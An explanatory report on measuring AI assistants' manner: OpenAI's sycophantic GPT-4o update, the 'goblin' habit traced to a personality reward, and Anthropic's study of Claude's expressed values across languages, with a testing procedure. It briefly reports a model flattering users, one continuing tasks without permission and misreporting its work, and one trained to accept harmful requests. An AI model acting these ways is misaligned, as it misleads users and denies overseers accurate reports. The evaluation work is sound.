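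OpenAI had to weigh good test scores and positive signals from users against the testers' impression of the model's manner, which it had not measured. It released the update because of the user signals, and later called that "the wrong call". Under the rules of the time, a bad manner was not a reason to stop a release, and the safety tests that could stop one mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

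### A new prompt, then the old model

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as expected. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the prompt from before and after the Sunday fix. The old version included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe", while the new one included an instruction to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old instruction wasn't the cause, and other observers said it had been in the prompt for much longer. It had seemed a likely cause because Grok had had trouble with a similar instruction and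 an OpenAI employee had at first blamed the system message.

A tester can separate the effects of the model and the prompt by running the old and new models with both the old and new prompts. Suppose that, with the old prompt, the old model praises 20% of weak business plans and the new model praises 60%. The 40-point rise must come from the model. If the new model praises only 35% with the new prompt, the prompt change has removed 25 of those 40 points. Changing the prompt can therefore be a good first remedy even when the prompt didn't cause the fault.

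Restoring the old model didn't fully solve the problem either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that Sunday that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, in a post quoted by Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025). One of those updates was the late-March version that OpenAI then restored, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI didn't go back further because doing so would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Users got a less flattering assistant than they had on Saturday, but a tester who took the March version as the standard would have compared later models with one that already flattered people.

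### The checks OpenAI adopted

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch. Problems with personality, reliability, deception or invented facts can now block a release, even if the evidence is only a proxy measurement or the judgement of testers and the A/B test looks good. OpenAI also said that it would

- add sycophancy tests to the release process
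- give more weight to hands-on testing
- sometimes offer an early version to volunteers first
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

The first promise matters most, because it changes what happens when experts and metrics disagree. A sycophancy test would have caught this fault, but the next fault may be one that no test covers yet, and testers' sense that a model feels off may again be the only warning. The promise is harder to verify than a test score, because outsiders can't see how often testers object or how often OpenAI acts on their objections.

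Behaviour now seems to carry more weight. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even before employees use it. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The decision followed internal tests in which the model sometimes continued tasks without permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

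In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised users more control. It argued that one default personality couldn't suit 500 million weekly users "across every culture and context", and said that people would be able to choose between several. The goblins came from one of these personalities.

### Counting goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) begins with the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked for phrases that it repeated too often. A safety researcher had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in its metaphors and asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Since the launch, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

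A rise of 175% means 2.75 times as many mentions, but OpenAI doesn't say how common the word was before. At the time, the numbers didn't look especially alarming.

Counting live responses can reveal a habit far too rare to show up in an ordinary test. Suppose one response in 10,000 mentioned goblins before the launch. In a test set of 10,000 answers, the expected number would rise from one to just under three, too small a change to distinguish from chance. In a million live responses from each version, the expected number would rise from 100 to 275, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 40.

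OpenAI and its users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, in March 2026. By then some people were complaining that "goblin" appeared in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. This time OpenAI broke the count down by personality. The system prompt for one option, "Nerdy", described the model as an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and instructed it to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

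To compare the rates, divide each group's share of mentions by its share of responses:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 / 0.34 ≈ 78

A Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions, on average, as a response from any other setting. This rules out a general internet trend, which OpenAI reasoned would have spread more evenly across settings. However, people who choose a nerdy assistant may also talk more about fantasy games. To exclude that explanation, OpenAI had to compare answers to the same request.

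### A reward for creature words

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from the model's training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were, but the smallest number that would produce 76.2% is 21, with the creature words ahead in 16. If creature words had no effect on the reward, they would come out ahead in 16 or more of 21 independent datasets only about 1.3% of the time, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance even with so few datasets.

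OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but a third of the mentions came from other settings, so it tracked the words during training both with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if they tripled from 3% to 9% of Nerdy answers, they would also have roughly tripled elsewhere, perhaps from 0.04% to 0.12%. A habit can therefore spread to every setting but still seem specific to one, because it remains much more common there. OpenAI concludes that the Nerdy training caused the wider habit. This fits the evidence well, but OpenAI doesn't report a training run without the reward for comparison.

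The company also describes a feedback loop. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for further training. If the reward favours playful answers and some of those mention goblins, the next batch of examples will contain more goblins, and the model trained on it will produce more again. Suppose a share *p* of answers contains the word, and answers with it are *k* times as likely to be selected as examples. The share among the examples is then

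*p*′ = *kp* / (1 − *p* + *kp*)

If *k* is 2 and the model reproduces a habit at the same rate as its training examples, a habit that starts in 0.1% of answers reaches only 0.8% after three rounds, but half of all answers after ten. Real training is less regular, but the calculation shows why a loop can run for a long time before anyone notices.

### When a trained habit spreads

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied why some habits stay in the setting where a model learned them and others spread beyond it. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on examples they had created in which every answer mentioned a goblin. In each run, they placed a different system prompt before the examples. They then counted mentions of goblins under that prompt and under others.

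How far the habit spread depended heavily on the training prompt. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its answers with that prompt and 39.4% with others. After training under the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, and the gap between the two rates was 61.9 percentage points. The researchers explain this by proposing that all of a model's roles share one default character. In their account, training under a prompt that keeps the model close to that character changes the character itself, while training under a more unusual prompt changes mainly the role. Across four habits and 15 prompts, the further a prompt's role was from the default, the more narrowly a habit tended to spread (correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama). The researchers measured this distance from the models' activations.

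The result changed when the model had already learned the habit without any system prompt. The first result alone would suggest that the goblin references in OpenAI's models should have stayed within the Nerdy personality.

| Goblin training | Mentions with the trained prompt | Mentions with other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Under one specific prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without a system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
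| Without a system prompt, then under one specific prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Much of the 68.0% was already present after the first stage. The second stage still added about 22 points under prompts it never used, though it had added almost nothing there when run on its own. So once a model mentions goblins in its ordinary answers, rewarding them in one personality can strengthen them in all the others. OpenAI describes something similar, in which reused outputs put goblins into the general training examples. The comparison is only an analogy, because these small models learned from examples with a goblin in every answer, while OpenAI's much larger models learned from a reward that merely favoured such words.

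Zhao and colleagues also tested a way to contain a habit. They added a penalty to training for any change in the answers the model gives without a system prompt:

*L* = *L*(task) + *D*(*f*₀ ‖ *f*)

Here *L*(task) is the usual training loss, and *D* measures how far the new model's probabilities *f* have moved from the original model's *f*₀ when there is no system prompt. With this penalty, Qwen's mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, and those under the trained prompt rose slightly to 61.0%. A developer could use a similar penalty when training optional personalities.

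### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that encouraged these mentions and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. These measures came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Its training examples contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI later found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons too. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 did with that setting off.

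Employees noticed this immediately when they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt prohibiting talk of "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo reports that the instruction appeared twice.

An instruction like this is only a stopgap because the model still has the habit. Like any fix in a prompt, it doesn't affect products that use a different prompt, and even in Codex users can remove it with a command that OpenAI published. The instruction also lists particular words, so the model may still be whimsical in other ways. Wu and colleagues warn that lists of banned words can change the surface of a text without changing the judgement behind it.

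A model may also follow such an instruction only part of the time. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen to accept every harmful request, then gave it a system prompt telling it to refuse them. It still accepted 26.2% of them, while the original model accepted none. Occasional mentions of goblins matter far less, but a company that uses a system prompt to correct a more serious habit should measure how often it still occurs.

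### A sudden change and a slow one

The flattery arrived in a single update, and users recognised it within a weekend without any measurements. Mentions of goblins increased over several releases. User complaints prompted that investigation too, but they were about overfamiliarity, and OpenAI found the cause only by counting words by version and personality. A single mention of a goblin is harmless and even charming, so few people would have reported it, whereas flattery about a bad business plan is plainly wrong the first time.

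Even a company that tests every release can miss slow drift if it compares each version only with the one before. Suppose a habit becomes 30% more common with each release and the company investigates any rise above 50%. After five releases the habit is 3.7 times as common, but no single rise has been large enough to investigate. If the company compared each version with a fixed starting point, it would investigate at the second release, when the total rise is 69%. It also needs to check the starting point itself, as the March version of GPT-4o shows.

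OpenAI gives no results by language in either account, so it's unclear whether the April update flattered people as much in Hindi as in English. It also doesn't say which languages the thumbs-up data came from. If most of the ratings came from a few large markets, users there may have shaped the assistant's manner everywhere, but this is speculation. A company that rents a model can't examine OpenAI's traffic, so it has to send its own equivalent test prompts in each language to the old and new versions.

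It's also unclear whether OpenAI's word count covered translations such as the German *Kobold*, and the model might favour a different creature in German. Wu and colleagues caution that English word lists transfer poorly to Chinese, where even splitting text into words requires explicit rules. They recommend calculating the share of responses that contain a phrase separately for each model, language and kind of task, then having people judge how many of those uses were unnecessary. The human check matters because a word can be frequent for good reasons. When OpenAI checked "frog", it found that most uses were appropriate.

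## Claude's expressed values in real conversations, by language and model

OpenAI investigated the flattery and the goblins after users complained, but published no results by language for either. In July 2026, Anthropic published a study comparing three Claude models across 20 languages. It uses real conversations on Claude.ai, so it measures Claude's treatment of users more directly than a questionnaire can.

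### From 3,307 values to 339 labels

The list of values comes from an earlier Anthropic project, in which Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used Claude to identify the values in conversations with the Claude 3 and 3.5 models. *Values in the Wild* defines a value as any consideration about what is good or right that an answer states or demonstrates. An answer can therefore express honesty without mentioning it, for instance by telling the baker that her sales forecast is too high.

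AI News' *How does AI judge?* reports that researchers started with 700,000 conversations and kept 308,210 that called for some judgement. They found 3,307 distinct values in Claude's answers and 2,483 in users' messages. Human reviewers agreed with the extracted values 98.8% of the time.

Some values, such as transparency, appeared in all kinds of conversations, but others depended heavily on the subject. Anthropic reports that Claude disproportionately brought up "healthy boundaries" in advice about relationships and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. If people in one country ask about relationships more often, Claude will seem to express different values there, even if it answers the same request the same way everywhere.

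For the July study, Anthropic merged values with similar meanings by hand, leaving 339. It then sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task. The conversations came from two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. The sample included roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language, covering Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai.

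Claude Sonnet 4.6 then marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in every conversation, making about 105 million judgements. A fixed list makes conversations easy to compare, but it can't reveal values that aren't on it. This list came from models that Anthropic had replaced by 2026, so it could miss values that only newer models express.

### Comparing similar conversations

Anthropic also had its tool record each conversation's task and topic and the values the user expressed, and it controlled for all three statistically. Without such controls, a difference in what people ask about can look like a difference in how Claude behaves across languages. Suppose Claude expresses warmth in 80% of conversations about personal problems and 30% of conversations about business, in both Hindi and English. If 60% of the Hindi conversations but only 20% of the English ones are about personal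 problems, and the rest are about business, warmth will appear in 60% of the Hindi conversations and 40% of the English ones. The 20-point gap comes entirely from the mix of topics, and it disappears when conversations on the same topic are compared.

Researchers can control only for differences they have recorded. Two bakers may both ask for feedback on a business plan when one has a finished plan and the other has half a page of notes. If people who write in Hindi more often bring early drafts, Claude may reasonably encourage them more. Anthropic mentions age, profession and region as possible influences. People who choose Opus may also differ from people who choose Sonnet in ways that affect the answers.

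Controlling for the user's values can also remove part of a real difference. A user may become warmer because Claude was warm first. If the tool then records warmth as one of the user's values, the adjustment will attribute some of Claude's behaviour to the user, and the measured gap between languages will be too small.

Sending the same requests in every language avoids both problems, because the tester decides what the user writes. These requests are less realistic than live conversations, though, so the two methods complement each other.

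### Reducing 339 values to four axes

Comparing 339 values across 20 languages would produce thousands of numbers. *Dimensionality reduction* replaces many measurements with a few, which is possible because some of them tend to occur together. In this invented table, 1 means a value is present in a conversation and 0 means it is absent.

| Conversation | Encouragement | Positivity | Accuracy | Rigour | Position |
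|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Encouragement usually comes with positivity, and accuracy with rigour. One number can therefore summarise most of each row:

position = ½(encouragement + positivity − accuracy − rigour)

*Principal component analysis*, a common technique, chooses the weights so that the positions keep as much of the original variation as possible. Each of the four values is present in half of the conversations and so has a variance of ¼, which makes the total variance 1. The positions have a variance of ⅔, so the axis captures 67% of the variation, and no other set of weights would capture more.

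The missing third is the difference between conversations 5 and 6. They share no values, but both are at 0. A conversation with none of the four values would also be at 0, so a middle position can mean that both kinds of value are present or that neither is.

Anthropic's 339 values produced four main axes:

- **Deference and caution:** accommodating what the user wants, or guarding against risk and harm
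- **Warmth and rigour:** encouragement and positive framing, or accuracy and precision
- **Depth and brevity:** explaining in detail, or doing only what the user asked
- **Candour and execution:** admitting uncertainty, or producing a polished and confident result

The values at the two ends of an axis can sometimes appear together. The Decoder reports that more warmth tended to come with less rigour, and more deference with less caution, but that a single conversation could show both candour and execution, or both depth and brevity.

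### Profiles of three models

Anthropic averaged the positions of each model's conversations. The table gives the results in standard deviations from the average of all conversations.

| Model | Average position | Distinctive behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.14 towards deference, 0.17 towards warmth, 0.14 towards brevity | Affirms the user's ideas, mirrors their tone, jokes, offers comfort |
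| Opus 4.6 | 0.09 towards deference, 0.10 towards rigour, 0.08 towards brevity | Gets straight to the point and does only what the user asked |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.24 towards caution, 0.23 towards depth | Challenges false assumptions, warns of risks unprompted, criticises candidly |

Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ much more on caution than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 do, despite the small change in version number. A company that moved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 would have shifted its assistant 0.33 standard deviations towards caution, while a move to Sonnet 4.6 would have shifted it 0.05 standard deviations away from it.

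Anthropic also writes that Opus 4.7 leans the most towards rigour, which is hard to reconcile with the table. Each model contributed about a third of the conversations, so the three averages on any axis should sum to roughly zero. Sonnet 4.6 averages 0.17 towards warmth and Opus 4.6 averages 0.10 towards rigour, so Opus 4.7 should average about 0.07 towards rigour, less than Opus 4.6. Anthropic may have been thinking of particular behaviours in which Opus 4.7 stands out, such as candid criticism.

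The profiles mostly match earlier descriptions of the models. Some users had commented that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models, and Anthropic had described Sonnet 4.6 as warm at launch. The company takes the match as a sign that its method measures something real. The users' comments support this a little, but the launch description supports it less because, as The Decoder points out, agreement with Anthropic's own account of its models isn't an independent check.

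### How large the differences are

If positions follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), a shift of 0.24 standard deviations puts about 59% of Opus 4.7's conversations on the cautious side of the overall average, compared with 50% for a model with no lean. About 57% of Sonnet 4.6's conversations are on the warm side. If one conversation were picked at random from each model, the Opus conversation would be more cautious about 61% of the time, so nobody could reliably tell the models apart from a single conversation.

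The choice of model also explains little of the variation between conversations. With three groups of equal size, the share it accounts for on the axis from deference to caution is the average of the squared shifts:

(0.14² + 0.09² + 0.24²) / 3 ≈ 0.028

That is about 3%. The rest comes from other things, such as differences between individual requests.

Small average shifts can noticeably change how often extreme answers occur. In a normal distribution, 2.3% of conversations are more than two standard deviations above the average. With Opus 4.7's shift of 0.24 towards caution, the share would be 3.9%, compared with 1.6% for Sonnet 4.6, so extremely cautious answers would be more than twice as common with Opus 4.7 as with Sonnet 4.6. This calculation depends more on the normal distribution than the 59% figure does, and positions built from yes-or-no labels may not follow that distribution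 closely at the extremes.

Chance is very unlikely to explain shifts of this size. Each language contributed about 15,500 conversations, so chance alone would rarely separate two languages' averages by more than about 0.02 standard deviations. Labelling errors and differences between users are a much greater concern.

### Profiles by language

Languages differed most on the axes for warmth and rigour and for candour and execution. Anthropic found these leans:

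| Axis | Strongest lean one way | Strongest lean the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth and rigour | Warmth in Hindi and Arabic | Rigour in English and Russian |
| Candour and execution | Candour in Dutch | Execution in Indonesian |
| Deference and caution | Deference in Arabic | Caution in English |
| Depth and brevity | Depth in English | Brevity in Arabic |

In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more humour and polite language, and affirmed people's ideas more often. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. For example, Claude might ask a baker where her figure of 200 customers comes from if she writes in English, but praise her idea for a bakery if she writes in Hindi.

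Both answers could still warn her about the missing reserve. A label records that encouragement or accuracy is present in a conversation, but not which facts the answer contains or how early they appear. The profiles therefore can't show whether the Hindi answers differ only in emphasis or also in substance.

They also don't show that Claude takes different positions in different languages. In the survey that The Argument published, chatbots in all six languages strongly disagreed with the claim that a son's education matters more than a daughter's. An assistant could express that disagreement gently in Arabic and bluntly in English, so its profile would differ between the two languages even though its position was the same.

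Anthropic describes Claude's lean towards candour in Dutch as owning up to its own errors. Claude might be more willing to admit mistakes in Dutch, or it might make more of them, in which case a higher candour score would reflect worse performance. A tester could tell these apart by counting how many errors Claude makes in each language and how many of those it admits.

Model and language seem to affect different parts of Claude's manner. The models differed most in caution and depth, which varied least between languages. So a company that changes models should first check whether its assistant warns people more or less often, and one that adds a language should check how the assistant frames criticism.

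A company also needs to know whether the gap between two languages is similar in every model. Suppose Hindi conversations are warmer than English ones by 0.1 standard deviations in one model, 0.5 in another and 0.9 in a third. The average gap is 0.5, which describes only the second model. Anthropic has 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language, which is enough to calculate the gap for each model separately. A customer choosing between the models would find those figures more useful than the averages.

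### What the four axes leave out

The four axes capture 15% of the variation in Claude's expressed values. The Decoder specifies that this is 15% of the variation left after the controls. The figure describes only how well four numbers summarise 339 labels, not how much of the variation language or model explains.

The four axes capture 15% of the variation in the 339 values. If the values occurred independently and counted equally, four axes would capture only about 1.2%. The axes therefore reflect real patterns in which values occur together, but they leave out 85% of the variation.

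A change that matters to users could easily be in that 85%. On each axis, roughly 250 to 280 of the 339 values have below-average weight, so a large change in one of them would hardly change the assistant's score. For example, if a new version stopped respecting users' religious customs, its four scores might look the same.

Testing every value separately would catch more of these changes but also produce false alarms. With the usual 5% threshold, 339 comparisons would flag about 17 values even if nothing had changed. A company could limit the false alarms by requiring much stronger evidence for each value, or by retesting the flagged ones in a fresh sample.

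### Claude as the labeller

Sonnet 4.6 labelled its own conversations as well as those of two other Claude models. It may use its own style as the baseline and label an answer as warm only when it is warmer than the one Sonnet 4.6 would have given. A labeller can also create a gap between languages by being more accurate in one than in another, as LLM judges did in the government institutes' test. If Sonnet 4.6 labels ordinary Hindi courtesy as warmth, some of the measured warmth in Hindi is labelling error.

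According to The Decoder, Anthropic checked the labeller for language bias by having people review some of the labels and by testing it on 800 conversations translated into eight languages. A consistent labeller should give the same conversation the same labels in every language. Anthropic still doesn't rule out some bias. The translation itself may add or remove warmth, which would look like a labelling error or hide one.

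Such a check also needs enough conversations to detect a small bias. Suppose a conversation's position typically changes by 0.7 standard deviations between the original and the translation because of random labelling differences. With 100 translated conversations per language, a bias of up to about 0.14 standard deviations could be mistaken for chance, which is nearly as large as Sonnet 4.6's lean towards warmth. With 800 per language, the limit falls to about 0.05.

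Using another company's model as a second labeller would test for a bias shared by the Claude family. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a similar check, in which OpenAI's GPT-5 graded a subsample of 250 prompts that Claude had already graded. The results differed most for Llama 4, and a manual review found that the two graders judged even-handedness differently. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed although one of them hadn't really engaged with the request. People need to read the answers where graders disagree like this, even if the disagreement doesn't show which grader is right.

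The descriptions of behaviour need more caution than the labels. Whenever Claude marked a value as present, it also wrote a short note on how the answer expressed it, and Anthropic grouped and summarised these notes. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the weaknesses of a similar process, used in a tool called Anthropic Insights. With this tool, Claude answers fixed questions about conversations, and researchers don't see the conversations themselves. The July study may well have used the same tool, though it describes its tool only as privacy-preserving.

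Insights can exaggerate problems. When Claude has to name a problem in every conversation, it finds one, and its summaries may describe mere agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic also warns that its published accuracy figures for the tool cover only the topics of conversations, not judgements about the model's behaviour. The July labels avoid some of the exaggeration because Claude can always answer "absent". But a phrase such as "pushing back on false assumptions" is still Claude's interpretation of what another Claude model did, and someone would have to read the conversations to check whether the assumptions were false.

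Insights gives each conversation a single topic, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several. If the July study did the same, its controls for topic were imprecise for about one conversation in ten.

Outsiders can't repeat the study because they don't have the conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a possible way round this. Groups at Stanford and Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each used Insights to study roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic could review their work for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and material that might help people misuse Claude, but had no other say in what they published. An outside group with this kind of access could label the same conversations with another model and check whether Claude still appeared warmer in Hindi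 than in English.

### What might cause the differences

Anthropic can only guess at the causes, which may include the amount of text in each language, the kind of text, and local conversational norms. Evidence that state-controlled news affects what models write about governments makes the first two plausible, but that evidence concerns political opinions, not warmth.

A shortage of training text doesn't explain the warmth in Hindi and Arabic very well. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* compares Claude's scores on a translated knowledge test with its scores in English. In a version from October 2025, the best results were 97.1% of the English score for German, 96.9% for Arabic, and 96.7% for both Hindi and Chinese. The weakest model in the comparison reached 80.1% in Hindi and 92.5% in German, so Hindi may well have had less training text. Still, knowledge can carry over from English more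 easily than manner does, and a model that knows the same facts in Hindi may have learned to deliver them differently.

Researchers could test whether conversational norms explain Claude's warmth by asking native speakers to write their own feedback on the bakery plan. If Hindi speakers also praise the plan more than Russian speakers do, Claude may be following a norm. Otherwise, the warmth probably has another cause. Naming a country barely changed Claude's advice in Pourdavood's experiment, so Claude doesn't seem to adapt much to the country alone, but the experiment measured the position Claude took and not how warmly it expressed it.

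Anthropic adds that evaluations in its *system cards*, the reports it publishes about its models, already show differences between languages in what Claude knows and how it handles sensitive requests. Those results could be read alongside the value profiles. For instance, if Claude knows less and is warmer in a particular language, it may be encouraging people partly because it can't find the faults in their plans.

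### Which differences are desirable

Anthropic isn't sure how much of this variation is desirable, and Claude's constitution doesn't settle it. This gap fits the way the company wrote the document, since it generally prefers to cultivate good judgement that a model can apply to each situation rather than give it clear rules.

A rule is easier to check across languages than judgement is. If the constitution required Claude to name a plan's most serious weakness in the first paragraph of its reply, a tester could count how often it does so in Hindi and in Russian. If Claude uses good judgement instead, it might put the weakness first for one reader and third for another, and a tester who finds a difference can't tell from the constitution whether Claude judged well in both cases. But judgement can handle situations that nobody wrote a rule for, which matters in a product that people use in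 dozens of languages.

Anthropic proposes to learn more from users. It could ask them about their wellbeing, their trust in Claude and the quality of Claude's decisions, and see how the answers relate to the values Claude expressed. People often rate flattering advice highly, so good ratings for trust or for Claude's decisions wouldn't show that the advice was sound. A correlation could also mislead, because people in distress probably get warmer answers and report lower wellbeing, which would make warmth look harmful.

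Speakers of the same language won't all want the same thing. A nervous first-time baker in Delhi may want encouragement, while an accountant there may want to hear about errors first. If Claude can already tell them apart from what they write, giving each a suitable answer matters more than Claude's average warmth in Hindi.

### Profiles before and after a release

Anthropic suggests calculating a model's value profile before release and again afterwards to flag unexpected shifts. This could have helped with OpenAI's flattering update. A model that validates doubts and encourages impulsive decisions would probably shift towards deference and warmth, and the profile would show this even if users rated the answers highly. A value profile would not have caught the overuse of the word "goblin", because a preference for a word isn't a value.

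AI News notes that the 2025 method needs a lot of real-world data and can't replace testing before release. For that testing, a developer could send a fixed set of realistic requests to the old and new models and label the answers. Live monitoring could then catch what the test set missed, including attempts to get round the model's rules that appear only in real use.

The number of conversations needed depends on the size of the shift. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of *d* standard deviations between two versions, at the usual 5% threshold, a company needs about

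*n* = 15.7 / *d*²

conversations with each version. A shift of 0.24 takes about 270 and a shift of 0.1 about 1,570. The company needs that many in each language, because a shift in Hindi alone would hardly show in an average dominated by English.

Comparisons over time also need a fixed reference point. Anthropic sets zero at the equally weighted average of three models and 20 languages, so zero represents neither neutral behaviour nor a target. If a fourth model with a lean of 0.4 towards caution were added to the sample, the average would move by 0.1 and Opus 4.7's lean would fall from 0.24 to about 0.14, even though Opus 4.7 itself hadn't changed. The company should keep the weights and reference sample fixed, and relabel old conversations whenever it replaces the labeller.

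Users may also behave differently after a release. METR studied coding conversations from a period that included the release of a new Claude model so that it could compare conversations before and after. Any difference could partly reflect new tasks that people try because they've heard the model is better, and a company would have to separate those from changes in the model itself.

Less common languages are the hardest to monitor in detail. To protect privacy, Anthropic discards any group in Insights with too few conversations or accounts, and it plans to raise the minimum substantially. A fault that affects a few dozen people writing in one of these languages might never appear in the results, so finding it would require test requests in that language.

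Companies that build their own products on Claude can't simply adopt the published profiles, which describe conversations on Claude.ai. Their system prompts and customers are different, so their assistants may express different values.

### Steering a profile

Anthropic proposes testing whether adjusting Claude's character training or system prompt changes its expressed values as intended, but the July study doesn't include such a test.

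A company could add a line such as "name the most serious weakness first" to its assistant's system prompt and label the answers with and without it. It would have to measure every language, including those where it is already happy with the answers. Suppose Hindi answers are 0.2 standard deviations towards warmth and English ones 0.2 towards rigour. If the new line moves both by 0.3 towards rigour, the Hindi answers end up 0.1 towards rigour and the English ones 0.5. Hindi users get franker feedback, but the gap between the languages is still 0.4, and the English answers may now be harsher than intended.

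## A worked procedure for one assistant in four languages

Suppose a firm offers an assistant that advises people about money in English, German, Arabic and Hindi. People ask it whether to take out a loan, how to pay off a credit card or whether an investment is a scam. The firm rents the model from a supplier and uses one English system prompt for all four languages. The firm is imaginary and its figures are illustrative, but the formulas and studies used here are real.

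### Step 1: Write down what must stay fixed

The first draft of the firm's rules includes "Be honest about risks, but stay encouraging." Everybody at the firm can agree with this, mainly because it doesn't settle what to do when the honest answer is discouraging.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) measured how models behave when two principles conflict. The researchers took random pairs from the 3,307 values that Anthropic had found in Claude's conversations. Language models then wrote requests that force an assistant to favour one value of a pair over the other, and twelve models answered them. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and the researchers used this scale to score the twelve models' answers.

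Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the twelve scores and counted 1.5 or more as high. A standard deviation can't exceed half the range, so at least two models must then be three or more points apart. Of more than 300,000 requests, over 220,000 produced a significant difference between at least two models, and over 70,000 divided most of the models. For example, one request was about whether an internet company should charge poor communities less. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for lower prices, while GPT-4.1 emphasised profitability.

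Different companies write different rules, so some disagreement between their models is expected. The more useful test for the firm involved five OpenAI models that are all covered by the same Model Spec. Three LLM judges compared the models' answers with the Spec. By majority vote, they found a problem with all five answers for 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and 5.1% of requests on which the models disagreed strongly. When the researchers read such cases, they found principles in the Spec that contradicted each other or allowed several interpretations. They caution that pretraining and other parts of training also affect the answers, so vague rules may explain only some of the divergence.

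The judges also disagreed with one another about what the rules meant. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for three raters, was only 0.42. In one case close to the firm's business, a user asked how a bank assesses loan applications, and the model gave a simplified example. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted the answer as educational. OpenAI's o3 rejected it under the rule "Avoid regulated advice", because the answer had no disclaimer and didn't recommend a qualified adviser. If the firm doesn't decide which interpretation it wants, the interpretation will depend on its judge model and may differ between languages.

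The firm therefore replaces its general principles with rules that two people can apply in the same way.

| First draft | Final rule |
|---|---|
| Be honest about risks | Name the most serious risk in the first two paragraphs and explain what it could cost the user |
| Stay encouraging | Praise and tone may vary between languages |
| Avoid regulated advice | Explain the options and their costs, and recommend a licensed adviser for investments |
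| Respect local customs | Adapt taxes, products and forms of address to the user's country |

Before using the rules, the firm gives two fluent speakers of each language the same 40 answers and has them apply the rules separately. If they often disagree about a rule, the firm rewrites it. This is a small version of the stress test, with people in place of models.

Even clear rules set only a minimum. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun, and the judge accepted every answer, but only some answers suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves. If the firm wants its assistant to suggest a next step whenever the assistant declines a request, it has to add that to the rules too.

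### Step 2: Test 200 items with the real system prompt

The firm writes 200 situations and agrees on the main risk in each before it sees any answers. In the bakery plan, the main risk is the missing reserve. Fluent speakers then adapt the situations to the four languages and check one another's work. Some of the imaginary users are calm, and others are excited or rude.

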